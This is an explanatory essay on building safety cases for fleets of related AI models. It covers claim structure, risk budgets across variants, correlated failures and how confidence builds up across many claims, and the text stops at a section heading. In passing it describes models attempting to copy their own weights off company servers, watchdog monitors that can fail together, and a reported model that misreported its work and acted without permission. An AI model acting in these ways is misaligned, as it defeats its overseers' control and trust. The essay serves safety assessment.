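# Safety cases for many deployed AI models that share a design

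## What a safety case is, and what makes a group of models a fleet

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use over a stated period. The system's developer usually writes it, an independent reviewer checks it, and a regulator or a company's board uses it to decide whether the system may go into service. The practice comes from heavy industry. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces it to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, aviation, medicine and defence have since adopted the practice.

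In several of these industries, safety had traditionally meant following set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because developers could follow the rules without thinking through the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, and the developer may choose whichever argument suits the system. That freedom appeals to people who work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), where methods change too fast for fixed rules to stay current.

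Buhl and colleagues treat a safety case as a document about one system, but AI developers rarely deploy just one. They run many copies of a model at once, adapt it for particular customers, sell it in several sizes and replace it within months. A group of models is a fleet when they share some part of their design and one safety case covers all of them. A shared design can save work, since a reviewer may learn something about the other members from evidence about one. It also means a fault in one member may be present in all of them.

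### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. An argument is the rule that connects evidence, or smaller claims, to the claim they support. A safety case has one top claim, which the developer divides into subclaims until each rests directly on evidence. The developer must also write down the assumptions, meaning the conditions under which the whole case holds.

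Engineers commonly draw a safety case as a tree in goal structuring notation (GSN). Rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which briefly state how the developer intends to support a goal. Circles hold solutions, which are references to evidence. Other boxes attach definitions and assumptions to the goals they qualify. A small diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning that nobody has supported it yet.

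Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary language model that anyone with a free online account can use. Their argument is that the model is too weak to cause a disaster even if it tried. A tree built from their ingredients could run like this:

- Goal 1: The system does not pose unacceptable risk in this deployment.
  - Definition: "unacceptable" means a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
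  - Strategy: show that the system stays below a set of capability "red lines".
    - Goal 2: The red lines cover the realistic routes to such an event. *Solutions: a risk identification report; the results of an expert consultation.*
    - Goal 3: The system crosses none of the red lines now. *Solutions: an evaluation report; a report by outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour.*
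    - Goal 4: The system will cross none of them while the case is in force. *Solution: a forecast of how far later improvements could raise its capabilities.*
      - Assumption: later improvements stay within a stated buffer, which allows for a year of progress in prompting and supporting software and for some further training. Past the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

Goal 1 holds only if goals 2, 3 and 4 all hold. The tree also makes gaps easier to find. Test results support goal 3 only if the tests reveal everything the model can do, but a model can score far better with one prompt than with another. The developer therefore needs another subclaim, that the testing method reliably elicits the model's abilities, and evidence for it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find this kind of gap in published AI work. One framework attaches evidence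 directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

An argument from weakness is only one option. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possibilities into four families:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- Control: it could not do so given the monitoring and restrictions around it.
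- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models grow more powerful. The choice of argument matters for a fleet because each family of argument depends on different components. An inability argument depends on what the models can do, while a control argument also depends on the monitor, which may be the same software for every model the developer runs.

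A safety case with a well-drawn tree can still be worthless. Hawkins cites the official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and amounted to paperwork. In its 2024 research plans on safety cases for AI, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, judged that nobody could yet build a full one for models significantly more advanced than those of the day. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described such cases as an "aspirational north star". Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects companies under commercial pressure to end up with a stamp of approval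 on unprincipled judgements. If he is right about single models, fleets have the same problem, because a fleet cannot be safe if one of its members is not.

### The macrosystem and its six steps

Clymer and colleagues come closest to treating a fleet as the object of a safety case. They use the term "macrosystem" for all the AI models, ordinary software and people that a developer deploys. Their example consists of OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment. A subsystem is a part small enough to analyse by itself, such as one GPT-4 instance and the watchdog models that check its outputs. In these terms, a fleet is the part of a macrosystem that consists of related models.

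The deployment window is the period during which the macrosystem operates in its setting, and extending it requires a new assessment. The developer must show that the probability of a catastrophe within that window is below an acceptable threshold. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example. They define a catastrophe as devastation of a specified severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, that would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of the AI systems. This includes devastation caused by human misuse or by a system acting on its own. "Severe outcome" is a more general term for the specified harm that a given safety case is meant to show will not occur.

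Their threshold applies to the macrosystem as a whole. A million copies do not get 0.1% each.

The method has six steps. The developer first defines the macrosystem and the deployment decision, specifies the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies the assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights. The developer then divides the macrosystem into subsystems, assesses the risk that a single subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome alone, and assesses the risk that several do so together. For the fifth step, Clymer and colleagues give the formula that treats the subsystems' failures as independent, but reject it as naive. The sixth step is needed because a group of models may be able to do things that no single model could.

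Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases start too late. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to decisions made throughout its development, not just to crash-free tests. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to likewise run from before training until the system is retired. Their objection is stronger for a fleet, because most of what its models share, such as the training data and training method, dates from before deployment. A developer who starts the safety case at release can easily describe the models and leave out the history they share.

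### Four kinds of fleet

In other fields, one safety case ordinarily covers many units. Hawkins works through the case for an insulin infusion pump, where a note attached to the top claim defines "infusion pump" as the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers. The argument therefore covers every pump built to that document. Copies of an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are exact, so in that respect AI models fit this pattern better than pumps do. But they fit it much worse in another respect, because anyone who holds the weights can alter them, and the result may no longer match the document.

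Four kinds of fleet differ in how much their members share. Instances are running copies of the same weights. Variants are models that a developer makes from another model by fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), distillation (training a new model on the old one's outputs), compression, or changing the safeguards. A family consists of models of different sizes that a developer trains with much the same recipe. Successive versions replace one another under the same product name. The table shows the usual pattern, which has exceptions.

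| Kind of fleet | Weights | Training data | Safeguards | Operators and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances of the same weights | Identical | Identical | Mostly the same; instructions and permitted tools can differ | Many users, very different tasks |
| Variants of one base model | Common starting point, then changed; new if distilled | Same for the base, different for each adaptation | The same, or deliberately altered | Often one customer or trade per variant |
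| Family of different sizes | Different | Largely the same | Often the same design, fitted to each size | Same developer; users choose by price and difficulty |
| Successive versions | Sometimes a common base, sometimes none | Overlapping, with additions | Revised between versions | Mostly the same users, at a later date |

The kinds overlap. A small member of a family may be a distilled copy of the large one, and so also a variant, and every variant runs as many instances. Closely related models can also behave differently. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release. According to the company's head of safety systems, it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment (how well a model keeps to what people want of it). It was less honest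 about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A reviewer who had approved GPT-6 Astra and assumed the next version would be at least as safe would have been wrong. OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model for further training, so a later release may share its base with the version the company held back.

A fleet's membership can also change without any decision by the person responsible for the safety case. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The owner of such an application can have a different fleet from the one reviewers approved only a day earlier.

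### Counting the models

The number of models in a fleet depends on what is counted. If a developer adapts one base model into 20 variants and keeps 500 copies of each running, the fleet has one base model, 20 variants or 10,000 running copies. Companies may also divide safety cases by workload or stage of use. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research workload that involves agentic inference, in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions. A workload might be a training experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing job, so the same weights can fall under several safety cases in one week. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during research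 and more on the model's own alignment later, so the same weights need a different argument for each of the three stages.

The choice of unit matters when a limit on risk applies "per model". If the limit is 0.1% a year, a fleet with one base model, 20 variants and 10,000 instances is allowed a total of 0.1% when the unit is the base model, 2% when it is the variant, and 1,000% when it is the instance, which places no limit on the fleet's total risk. A developer could therefore relax its own standard by changing what it counts as a model. Naming the unit and also setting a limit for the whole fleet would prevent this.

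For most purposes the variant is the sensible unit to count, because design differences between variants can make one more dangerous than another. Instances of the same variant differ in the tasks people give them, and it is simpler to measure that use in tasks per year than to count each instance as another model.

The calculations from here on use an invented fleet of this kind. A developer makes 20 variants of one base model and monitors them all with the same software. Each variant performs one million tasks a year, so the fleet performs 20 million. The limit is a 1% chance that any of the 20 causes the severe outcome during the one-year deployment window. If every task carried the same risk, this limit would allow roughly one severe outcome in two billion tasks.

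None of these numbers comes from a real deployment, and they are round to make the sums easy to check. The limit is not a recommendation. It is lax, at ten times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as their example and 100,000 times the yearly figure in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, but showing that it is met still turns out to be hard.

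## What "each model is safe" and "all models are safe" claim

The 1% limit for the invented fleet applies to all 20 variants together. A developer who announces that its models are safe may mean something much weaker, because that sentence can express at least four different claims. Two words need fixing first. A model fails when it causes the severe outcome by itself during the deployment window. It misbehaves when it does something it should not, whether or not serious harm follows. With a limit of 1% a year, the four claims are:

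- Average claim: the mean of the 20 models' chances of failing is at most 1%.
- Each-model claim: every one of the 20 has at most a 1% chance of failing.
- All-models claim: the chance that any of the 20 fails is at most 1%.
- Fault-tolerant claim: the chance that the fleet causes the severe outcome, through one model or several together, is at most 1%, even if individual models misbehave.

### Which claims imply which

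If all four claims use the same risk limit, the fault-tolerant claim implies the all-models claim, which implies the each-model claim, which implies the average claim. If the fleet causes no severe outcome, no single model in it causes one. The chance that some model fails cannot be lower than the chance that a particular model fails. If no model's risk exceeds 1%, the average risk cannot either.

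None of these implications holds in reverse. Suppose 19 variants each have a 0.1% chance of failing, while one adapted by the developer for a security firm, with most safeguards removed, has a 10% chance. The mean is 0.6%, so the average claim holds, but one variant has ten times the permitted risk. Now suppose all 20 have exactly a 1% chance. The each-model claim holds, but if failures are independent, the chance that at least one model fails is 18.2%. Finally, suppose each model completes one harmless-looking part of a cyberattack. No model causes the attack by itself, so the all-models claim can hold while the fault-tolerant claim fails.

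In aviation, too, a fault can pose an acceptable risk on each flight but an unacceptable risk across the fleet. The draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a guide for engineers at the American aviation regulator, the FAA, contains a worked example about an imaginary airliner. A capacitor in its entertainment system has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, and once it burned through its casing. The engineer puts an occupant's risk of death from this fault at 3.5 in a billion per flight hour, nearly 30 times below the guideline of one in ten million. But over the roughly 8.5 million hours these aircraft have left to fly, the engineer expects 0.03 crashes, weighting each by the share of occupants it would kill. That exceeds the guideline of 0.02, so the example ends with a recommendation to make the repair mandatory.

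Conversely, a fault may affect so few flights that the fleet total looks acceptable while the people on those flights face too much danger. *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a National Academies review of the handbook's 2011 edition, gives this as the reason the FAA also calculates individual risk. This is consistent with the implications above, which hold only if both limits use the same measure, because the FAA sets the individual limit per flight hour and the fleet limit for the remaining life of the fleet.

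An AI fleet can have the same problem. A variant that performs only 100 tasks a year and fails once in 100,000 tasks adds about 0.1% to the fleet's yearly risk. But its customer faces a risk per task 20,000 times the fleet's maximum allowable average of one in two billion.

### From the risk of one model to the risk of 20

Let N be the number of models and p the chance that each one fails. The chance that at least one fails depends on how the failures are related, but it always lies in this range:

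p ≤ P(at least one model fails) ≤ Np

The chance that at least one model fails cannot be below p, because it covers every case in which model 1 fails. It cannot be above Np, the sum of all N models' chances of failing, because that sum counts every case in which some model fails, once for each model that fails in it. This upper limit is called the union bound. The two limits together are an example of the Fréchet inequalities, which bound the probability of combined events when nobody knows how the events are related.

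Each model gets through the year without failing with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent, all N models do so with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 20 models that each have a 1% chance of failing, this probability is 18.2%, between the lower bound of 1% and the upper bound of 20%.

Both bounds can be reached. The chance that at least one variant fails in a given year is 1% if all 20 share a hidden fault and an event that happens one year in a hundred makes them all fail together. It is 20% if there is a 20% chance that a saboteur has corrupted exactly one variant, picked at random, and the corrupted variant is certain to fail. Each variant then has a 1% chance of failing, but no two fail in the same year.

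### Dividing a fleet limit among the models

A developer can use the union bound to set a limit on each model's chance of failure. If these limits add up to 1%, the chance that any model fails is at most 1%, however the failures are related. Split equally among twenty models, the limit is 0.05% each, which matches the fleet's average of one failure in two billion tasks. A limit of 1% per model would allow one in 100 million.

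If every model has the same limit, any limit above 0.05% fails to guarantee the same result. At 0.06% per model, a fleet in which no two models fail in the same year has a 1.2% chance of a failure. Proving that failures are independent would raise the permitted risk per model only from 0.05% to 0.0502%. Higher limits are possible only if failures tend to coincide, and the limit reaches the full 1% per model if they always do. In that case, the developer would be arguing for a looser standard because one fault would make every model fail at once. A reviewer might well dislike that argument, even though the arithmetic is correct.

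The shares do not have to be equal. A variant that controls equipment for power companies might get 0.62%, leaving 0.02% for each of the other 19. Either way, the developer has used the whole 1%. To add a 21st variant, it must shrink the existing shares, to about 0.048% each if they are equal, and evidence that was barely sufficient for the first 20 will no longer be enough. A developer who expects to add variants would do better to keep part of the limit in reserve.

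### The same number of failures, grouped differently

The expected number of failures is Np regardless of how the failures are related. For 20 models, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, it is 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation for queries, multiplying the number of queries by the chance of failure on each one. Dependence changes how the failures are grouped, as this calculation for the 20 models shows.

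| How the failures are related | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more | Average number in a year with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same year | 0.2 | 20% | None | 1 |
| Independent | 0.2 | 18.2% | About 1 in 730,000 | 1.1 |
| Always all 20 together | 0.2 | 1% | 1% | 20 |

Correlation makes at least one failure less likely and many failures at once more likely. The FAA's fleet figure is an expected number, so it would be the same in all three rows.

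A risk shared by every model in a fleet does not average out as the fleet grows. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, proves this for AI agents built on the same underlying model. It measures risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent falls towards the ordinary expected loss if agents fail only independently, but not if a common shock can hit them all.

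If a shock comes in 1% of years and causes a loss of 100 units per agent, and there are no other losses, the expected loss is one unit per agent per year. But the average loss over the worst 5% of years is 20 units per agent, whether the developer runs 20 agents or 10,000. The theorem establishes that running more agents cannot average such a shock away, but not how often one occurs. Nagaraj and Lee describe their own numbers as illustrative.

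### Which claim suits which harm

If a customer-service model wrongly promises a refund, the harm is local and the company can correct it. Ten such mistakes are roughly ten times as bad as one, so the total matters and an average claim may be enough, provided that no customer's variant is much worse than the rest. An average is a poor standard for an event that kills thousands of people, because even one such event is unacceptable. The safety case then needs an all-models claim, or a fault-tolerant claim if several models could cause the event together.

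Some harms are manageable one at a time but not all at once. A hospital can manage for a day without its scheduling assistant, but a region would struggle if every hospital lost its assistant on the same morning. Insurers already make this distinction. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites remarks by Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one client but cannot easily price the correlated losses that would follow a failure at an AI provider. The chance of many failures is therefore more informative to insurers than the chance of at least one.

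The right claim also depends on who will use it. A hospital that buys one variant wants the each-model claim for that variant, since a good average could hide a bad model. A regulator responsible for the public wants a claim about the whole fleet. The National Academies committee makes a similar distinction in aviation, where individual risk reflects the passenger's position and fleet risk reflects the operator's. The developer needs an each-model claim to reassure customers and a fleet-wide claim to decide whether to deploy. The average also helps the developer forecast complaints and costs, but it is the easiest figure to make look good.

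### Why the independent formula is naive

Clymer and colleagues have several objections to the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n. The one they explain is that developers watch their systems and respond to what they see, which doesn't concern a shared design. If a developer catches a model trying to copy its own weights off the company's servers, it will probably tighten the controls on every similar model, which changes the risk from all later attempts.

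In the simplest example, the developer withdraws all its models after the first clear attempt it catches. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches any. If the attempts are independent, and each has a chance S of succeeding and the developer has a chance C of catching it, the chance that a success comes first is S/(S + C).

Suppose each of the 20 variants makes one attempt during the year. Each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, an 89% chance of being detected and a 10% chance of failing unnoticed. The independent formula gives an 18.2% chance of at least one success. Withdrawing the fleet after the first detection reduces this to 1/90, or 1.1%, which is still just over the limit.

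The improvement depends on the attempts coming one after another. If all 20 come within an hour, before anyone can respond, the chance returns to 18.2%. Clymer and colleagues add that a system whose failed attempt goes unnoticed may learn about the controls and do better next time. They suggest allowing systems some failed practice attempts before measuring how often the systems succeed.

### Claims that tolerate individual misbehaviour

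The developer could try to prove the stronger claim that all its models always behave safely. Clymer and colleagues think rare failures are a fundamental barrier to proving this for a large population of models. Users send models far more inputs than testers do, so an input that triggers dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use.

They turn instead to properties that individual systems can violate as long as other systems keep them in check. Their analogy is a brake cable that never snaps in testing but will eventually snap in one of the many cars sold. A designer can fit independent brakes to each wheel so the driver can still stop. In their AI version, an agent and its two watchdog models must all misbehave before a catastrophe can happen.

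This approach lets the developer show less about each model, but the developer must also show that the models rarely fail on the same task. Suppose the agent and two watchdogs each misbehave on one task in 1,000. If they do so independently, all three misbehave on one task in a billion. Over the fleet's 20 million tasks a year, that gives about a 2% chance of the severe outcome, twice the limit. If they always misbehave on the same tasks, the severe outcome happens on one task in 1,000, or 20,000 times a year. To meet the limit, no more than about one in two million of the agent's lapses could get past both watchdogs.

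Correlation lowers the chance that at least one model fails, but it works against the developer when it makes several safeguards more likely to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

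A standard result in computer science is that a network needs at least 3f + 1 machines to keep working when f of them fail in arbitrary ways, so four machines can tolerate one failure. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns against relying on this result when the machines are language models that check one another's work. Models from the same family may share a weakness that makes them all fail in the same way, in which case adding more of them offers little protection. The paper's threat model treats the correlation between such checkers as potentially high unless calibration data justify a lower estimate. That seems the right default for a safety case too, since the developer has to make the argument.

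A developer can also tolerate errors without assuming they are independent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI system that might sabotage research through the papers it writes. The sketch treats each error as if a highly capable adversary had chosen it. It argues that the system makes few errors, that continued training keeps the error rate low, and that a few bad actions cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

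This avoids the independence assumption only if the developer can limit the number of errors in any short period, not just the average rate. Suppose the severe outcome needs ten errors on the same day, and the fleet makes an error on one task in 100,000, which comes to 200 errors a year. If the errors occur independently and evenly over the year, the chance that any day in a given year has ten is about one in seven million. But if users discover a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), 20 of those 200 errors could come in one afternoon, with no change in the yearly rate.

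Clymer and colleagues recognise the problem and divide the argument in two. The developer first measures how often systems misbehave separately and shows that these incidents will not coincide to a dangerous degree. It then lists the possible causes of joint misbehaviour and argues that each is unlikely. Measuring is easier because a developer who releases a system in stages can see the rate of separate incidents rising and halt the release in time. Joint misbehaviour may come without such warning, and nobody can be sure that the list of causes is complete. Clymer and colleagues call the agent-and-watchdog arrangement "particularly dubious" because its models see many of the same inputs. The invented fleet's shared monitor is a further weakness, since a single fault in it could leave every variant unmonitored at once.

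## How doubt builds up in a long conjunction of claims

The developer of the invented fleet wants to show that the chance of any variant causing the severe outcome within a year is at most 1%. That 1% is a probability about the models. An assessor who reads the safety case also needs a probability about the argument, which is how likely the developer's claim is to be true. A variant may cause the severe outcome even if the claim is true, since the claim allows a 1% chance of that, and the year may pass without harm even if the claim is false.

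*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence in an argument to confidence in a weather forecast. "Tomorrow will be sunny" is a claim about the weather, and how much confidence it deserves depends on the forecaster's record. If one in 20 of the days forecast to be sunny is not, the forecast deserves 95% confidence. The other 5% is doubt, which is one minus the probability that an assessor gives to a claim being true.

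Most safety cases depend on a conjunction of subclaims, which is false if any one of them is false. Small doubts about the subclaims can therefore add up to a large doubt about the whole case.

### Thirty claims at 99% each

The chain rule of probability gives the chance that n claims are all true:

P(all true) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2, given claim 1) × … × P(claim n, given all the others)

This rule always holds, but it is hard to use because the assessor has to judge the thirtieth claim while supposing that the other 29 are true. If the claims are independent, learning that some are true does not change the probability of the rest, and the assessor can multiply the separate probabilities.

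A lower bound requires no assumption about dependence. The conjunction is false only if at least one claim is false, and the chance of that cannot exceed the sum of the doubts. This is the union bound again, applied to false claims instead of failing models:

P(all true) ≥ 1 − (doubt 1 + doubt 2 + … + doubt n)

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who study safety arguments, call this the "sum of doubts" method. Their 2025 paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, lists it as needing no assumptions about dependence, and the derivation above uses none. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly describe it as assuming independence.

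Suppose a safety case rests on 30 claims, perhaps one for each of the 20 variants and ten about what they share, and the assessor is 99% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99^30, or about 74%. Whether or not they are independent, the chance is at least 70% and at most 99%, the upper limit because a conjunction cannot be more likely than its least likely member. A 1% doubt about each claim can therefore add up to a 30% doubt about the whole case.

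| Number of claims, each at 99% | Chance all are true, if independent | Lower bound from the sum of doubts | Confidence each claim needs to guarantee 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 93% | 99.29% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 74% | 70% | 99.83% |
| 100 | 37% | 0% | 99.95% |

The chance that all 30 claims are true falls to 70% if no two are ever false together, and rises to 99% if a single hidden mistake would make them all false. Real cases usually lie between the figure for independent claims and 99%, because many claims depend on the same people and tools. If half of each claim's doubt comes from one shared assumption and the other half is independent, the chance is about 86%.

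That higher figure has a weakness. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) starts from a real safety case whose writers discovered, after issuing it, that one piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. The tree diagram did not show which branches relied on that equipment. Hobbs and colleagues built an example case for a railway control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence, and recorded who had approved each item and when. Their program flagged that a fictional reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%.

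When an AI developer tests all 20 variants with the same evaluation software, the test claims are more likely to all be true together, but a single bug in the software could undermine all of them.

### Accepting every claim but not all of them

Assessors rarely write down probabilities. They approve supporting claims one at a time, and once they have approved them all, they treat the top claim as established. Two puzzles from philosophy show why this can go wrong even when each approval is reasonable.

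Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The chance that ticket 1 loses is 99.9%, which seems high enough to accept that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. Anyone who accepts all 1,000 statements, and whatever follows from them, must conclude that no ticket will win, even though they know that one will. In this example, the 1,000 doubts of 0.1% add up to 100%, which is exactly the chance that at least one of the statements is false.

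In David Makinson's preface paradox of 1965, a writer has checked every statement in her long book and believes each one. She writes in the preface that some errors surely remain, because careful writers before her have always missed a few. Believing each statement and expecting errors both seem rational, yet her beliefs cannot all be true. An assessor's position is closer to hers than to the lottery ticket holder's, because he has examined each claim on its merits and also knows that other people's well-examined safety cases have turned out to contain mistakes.

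Kyburg responded by giving up the rule that anyone who accepts two statements must also accept their conjunction. On this view, all 30 of the assessor's signatures can stand, but they do not amount to acceptance of the top claim, which someone has to assess separately. This is awkward for safety cases, because their tree structure is meant to carry acceptance up from the evidence to the top claim.

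Other philosophers deny that a high probability is enough for acceptance. The ticket holder knows only the odds and has no specific reason to think that this ticket will lose. An assessor who took this view would refuse to sign a claim supported only by a general success rate. This resolves the lottery paradox but helps much less with the preface paradox, where the author has a specific reason for every sentence. It would also make many claims about AI hard to accept, because much of the evidence is statistical, such as a count of failures in 10,000 trials.

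Richard Jeffrey defended a more radical answer, which drops acceptance and keeps only degrees of belief. Instead of signing off on each claim, the assessor would give it a probability, such as 99%, and whoever decides on deployment would weigh the combined probability against the stakes. No contradiction arises because nobody accepts any claim outright, but it is difficult to get 30 probabilities that deserve trust.

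The developer can also keep both the signatures and the conjunction but demand more of each claim as the number of claims grows. It fixes the doubt it can tolerate in the top claim, say 5%, and divides it equally among the 30 claims, much as it divided the fleet's risk limit among the models. Signing a claim then means that the doubt in it is below a sixth of a percentage point. Signers therefore need to know how many claims there are, and adding a claim later means reviewing the old signatures, because each claim's share shrinks.

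Using the sum of doubts as a budget seems the most practical answer for a safety case, because it requires no judgement about how the claims depend on one another. It also shows how demanding the standard is. An assessor who meets it is wrong about one claim in 600, and would need many hundreds of checked judgements to demonstrate this. Frontier AI is a young field, and few of its safety claims have been open to checking for long.

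### Soundness first, numbers afterwards

With Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby try to keep the yes-or-no judgement separate from the probability. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), also separates the number in a claim from confidence in the claim. For example, an assessor may be 95% confident in the claim that a system's reliability is better than 99.9%.

In their method, the assessor checks the logic first. In a sound argument, the subclaims at every step guarantee the claim above them, and the evidence at the bottom is strong enough to count as establishing what it supports. A step can have a side-claim that states the conditions under which it works, such as that a list of hazards is complete. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence could be wrong. For each defeater, the developer must refute it, change the system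 or the argument, or justify accepting the doubt because the risk is negligible. The assessor assigns probabilities to the evidence and assumptions only after this, and then works upwards to a figure for the top claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, offered two ways to do that last calculation, multiplying the confidences or adding up the doubts, and showed that confidence falls quickly with both. If a claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, each at 99%, multiplying gives it 96% confidence. A claim supported by four claims like that has 85%. Multiplying gives 52% at the third level and 7% at the fourth, where adding up the doubts leaves no confidence.

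A tree with four such levels has 256 items at the bottom. Both calculations depend only on those items, not on the shape of the tree above them, so a more thorough argument can score worse than a careless one. For example, DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires detailed requirements for more critical software, as an intermediate step between the high-level requirements and the code. The extra evidence for this step would by itself lower the product. But engineers can check two small steps with much more confidence than one large one, so the longer argument deserves more trust. The calculation reflects this only if the assessor raises the confidence in each step to match.

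A developer could also improve its score by deleting claims, but this would only move the doubt to the side-claim that the remaining claims are sufficient. A reviewer who sees an unusually short list of claims should examine that side-claim first.

### A fragment of a frontier AI case

Barrett and colleagues applied these two calculations to part of a published template for an AI safety case. The template's top claim is that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The fragment concerns new kinds of attack that nobody can test for in advance, and its claim is that the developer can detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it:

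- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The system goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in what the evidence establishes, and further doubts about the side-claims, the product came to about 20%. The sum-of-doubts method gave a result below zero, so it guarantees no minimum confidence. Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the fragment. Three links from evidence to a subclaim and four side-claims need probabilities, and each of these seven must be about 99.3% by either method.

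They expected that to be extremely difficult for any of the claims, and the fragment is a small part of a much larger case. They left open whether any practical method could provide the confidence needed for catastrophic harms. Their starting numbers were only illustrations, so the study shows how strict the arithmetic is but gives little evidence about how safe any actual system might be.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the fragment and found that multiplying the confidences is exactly right for it, even though the subclaims are not independent. Barrett and colleagues had themselves raised the objection that the product assumes independence, since the same budget and the same team may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. Staff can update the safety case only after someone has detected the attack, and the subclaim about updating already assumes detection. The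 confidences are therefore the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires, and the result is low because the inputs are low.

Barrett and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this doubt. A developer can support one claim with several different arguments, so that the claim may still have support if one argument is flawed. The developer can also include a probability in the claim. An assessor can reasonably be surer that "the chance of damage above a stated sum is at most 1%" than that "there is no cyber risk", because the first claim is weaker.

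In the Delphi method, experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. One proposal for estimating the input probabilities is to use a version of this method with language models instead of experts, which makes the exercise easy to repeat. But the estimates can be consistent across repetitions and still be wrong.

### Different rules for different steps

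Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. In their 2025 method, an assessor first works out why a step has several subclaims, then chooses a formula.

If two subclaims support the same conclusion by unrelated means, the combined doubt is the product of their individual doubts. For example, a program may be required to contain no unreachable code. If testing gives 95% confidence that it contains none and automated analysis of the code gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. This depends on the two methods having unrelated flaws. If the assessor is only 90% sure of that, confidence drops to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

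If the subclaims divide the possible problems between them, the method takes a weighted average. If they build on one another in sequence, as in the cyber example, it uses the chain rule. The choice makes a great difference. For three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%, Bloomfield and Rushby list results that include the following:

| Relation between the three subclaims | Confidence in the claim above |
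|---|---|
| Unknown, and all are necessary (sum of doubts) | At least 55% |
| Independent, and all are necessary (product) | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the last (chain rule, with their example conditional values) | 76.1% |
| Equal shares of the possible problems (average) | 85% |
| Unrelated ways to support the same claim (product of the doubts) | 99.7% |

An assessor could turn a weak case into a strong one by choosing a lower row in this table. The developer should therefore have to defend the choice of rule as carefully as the numbers.

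### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

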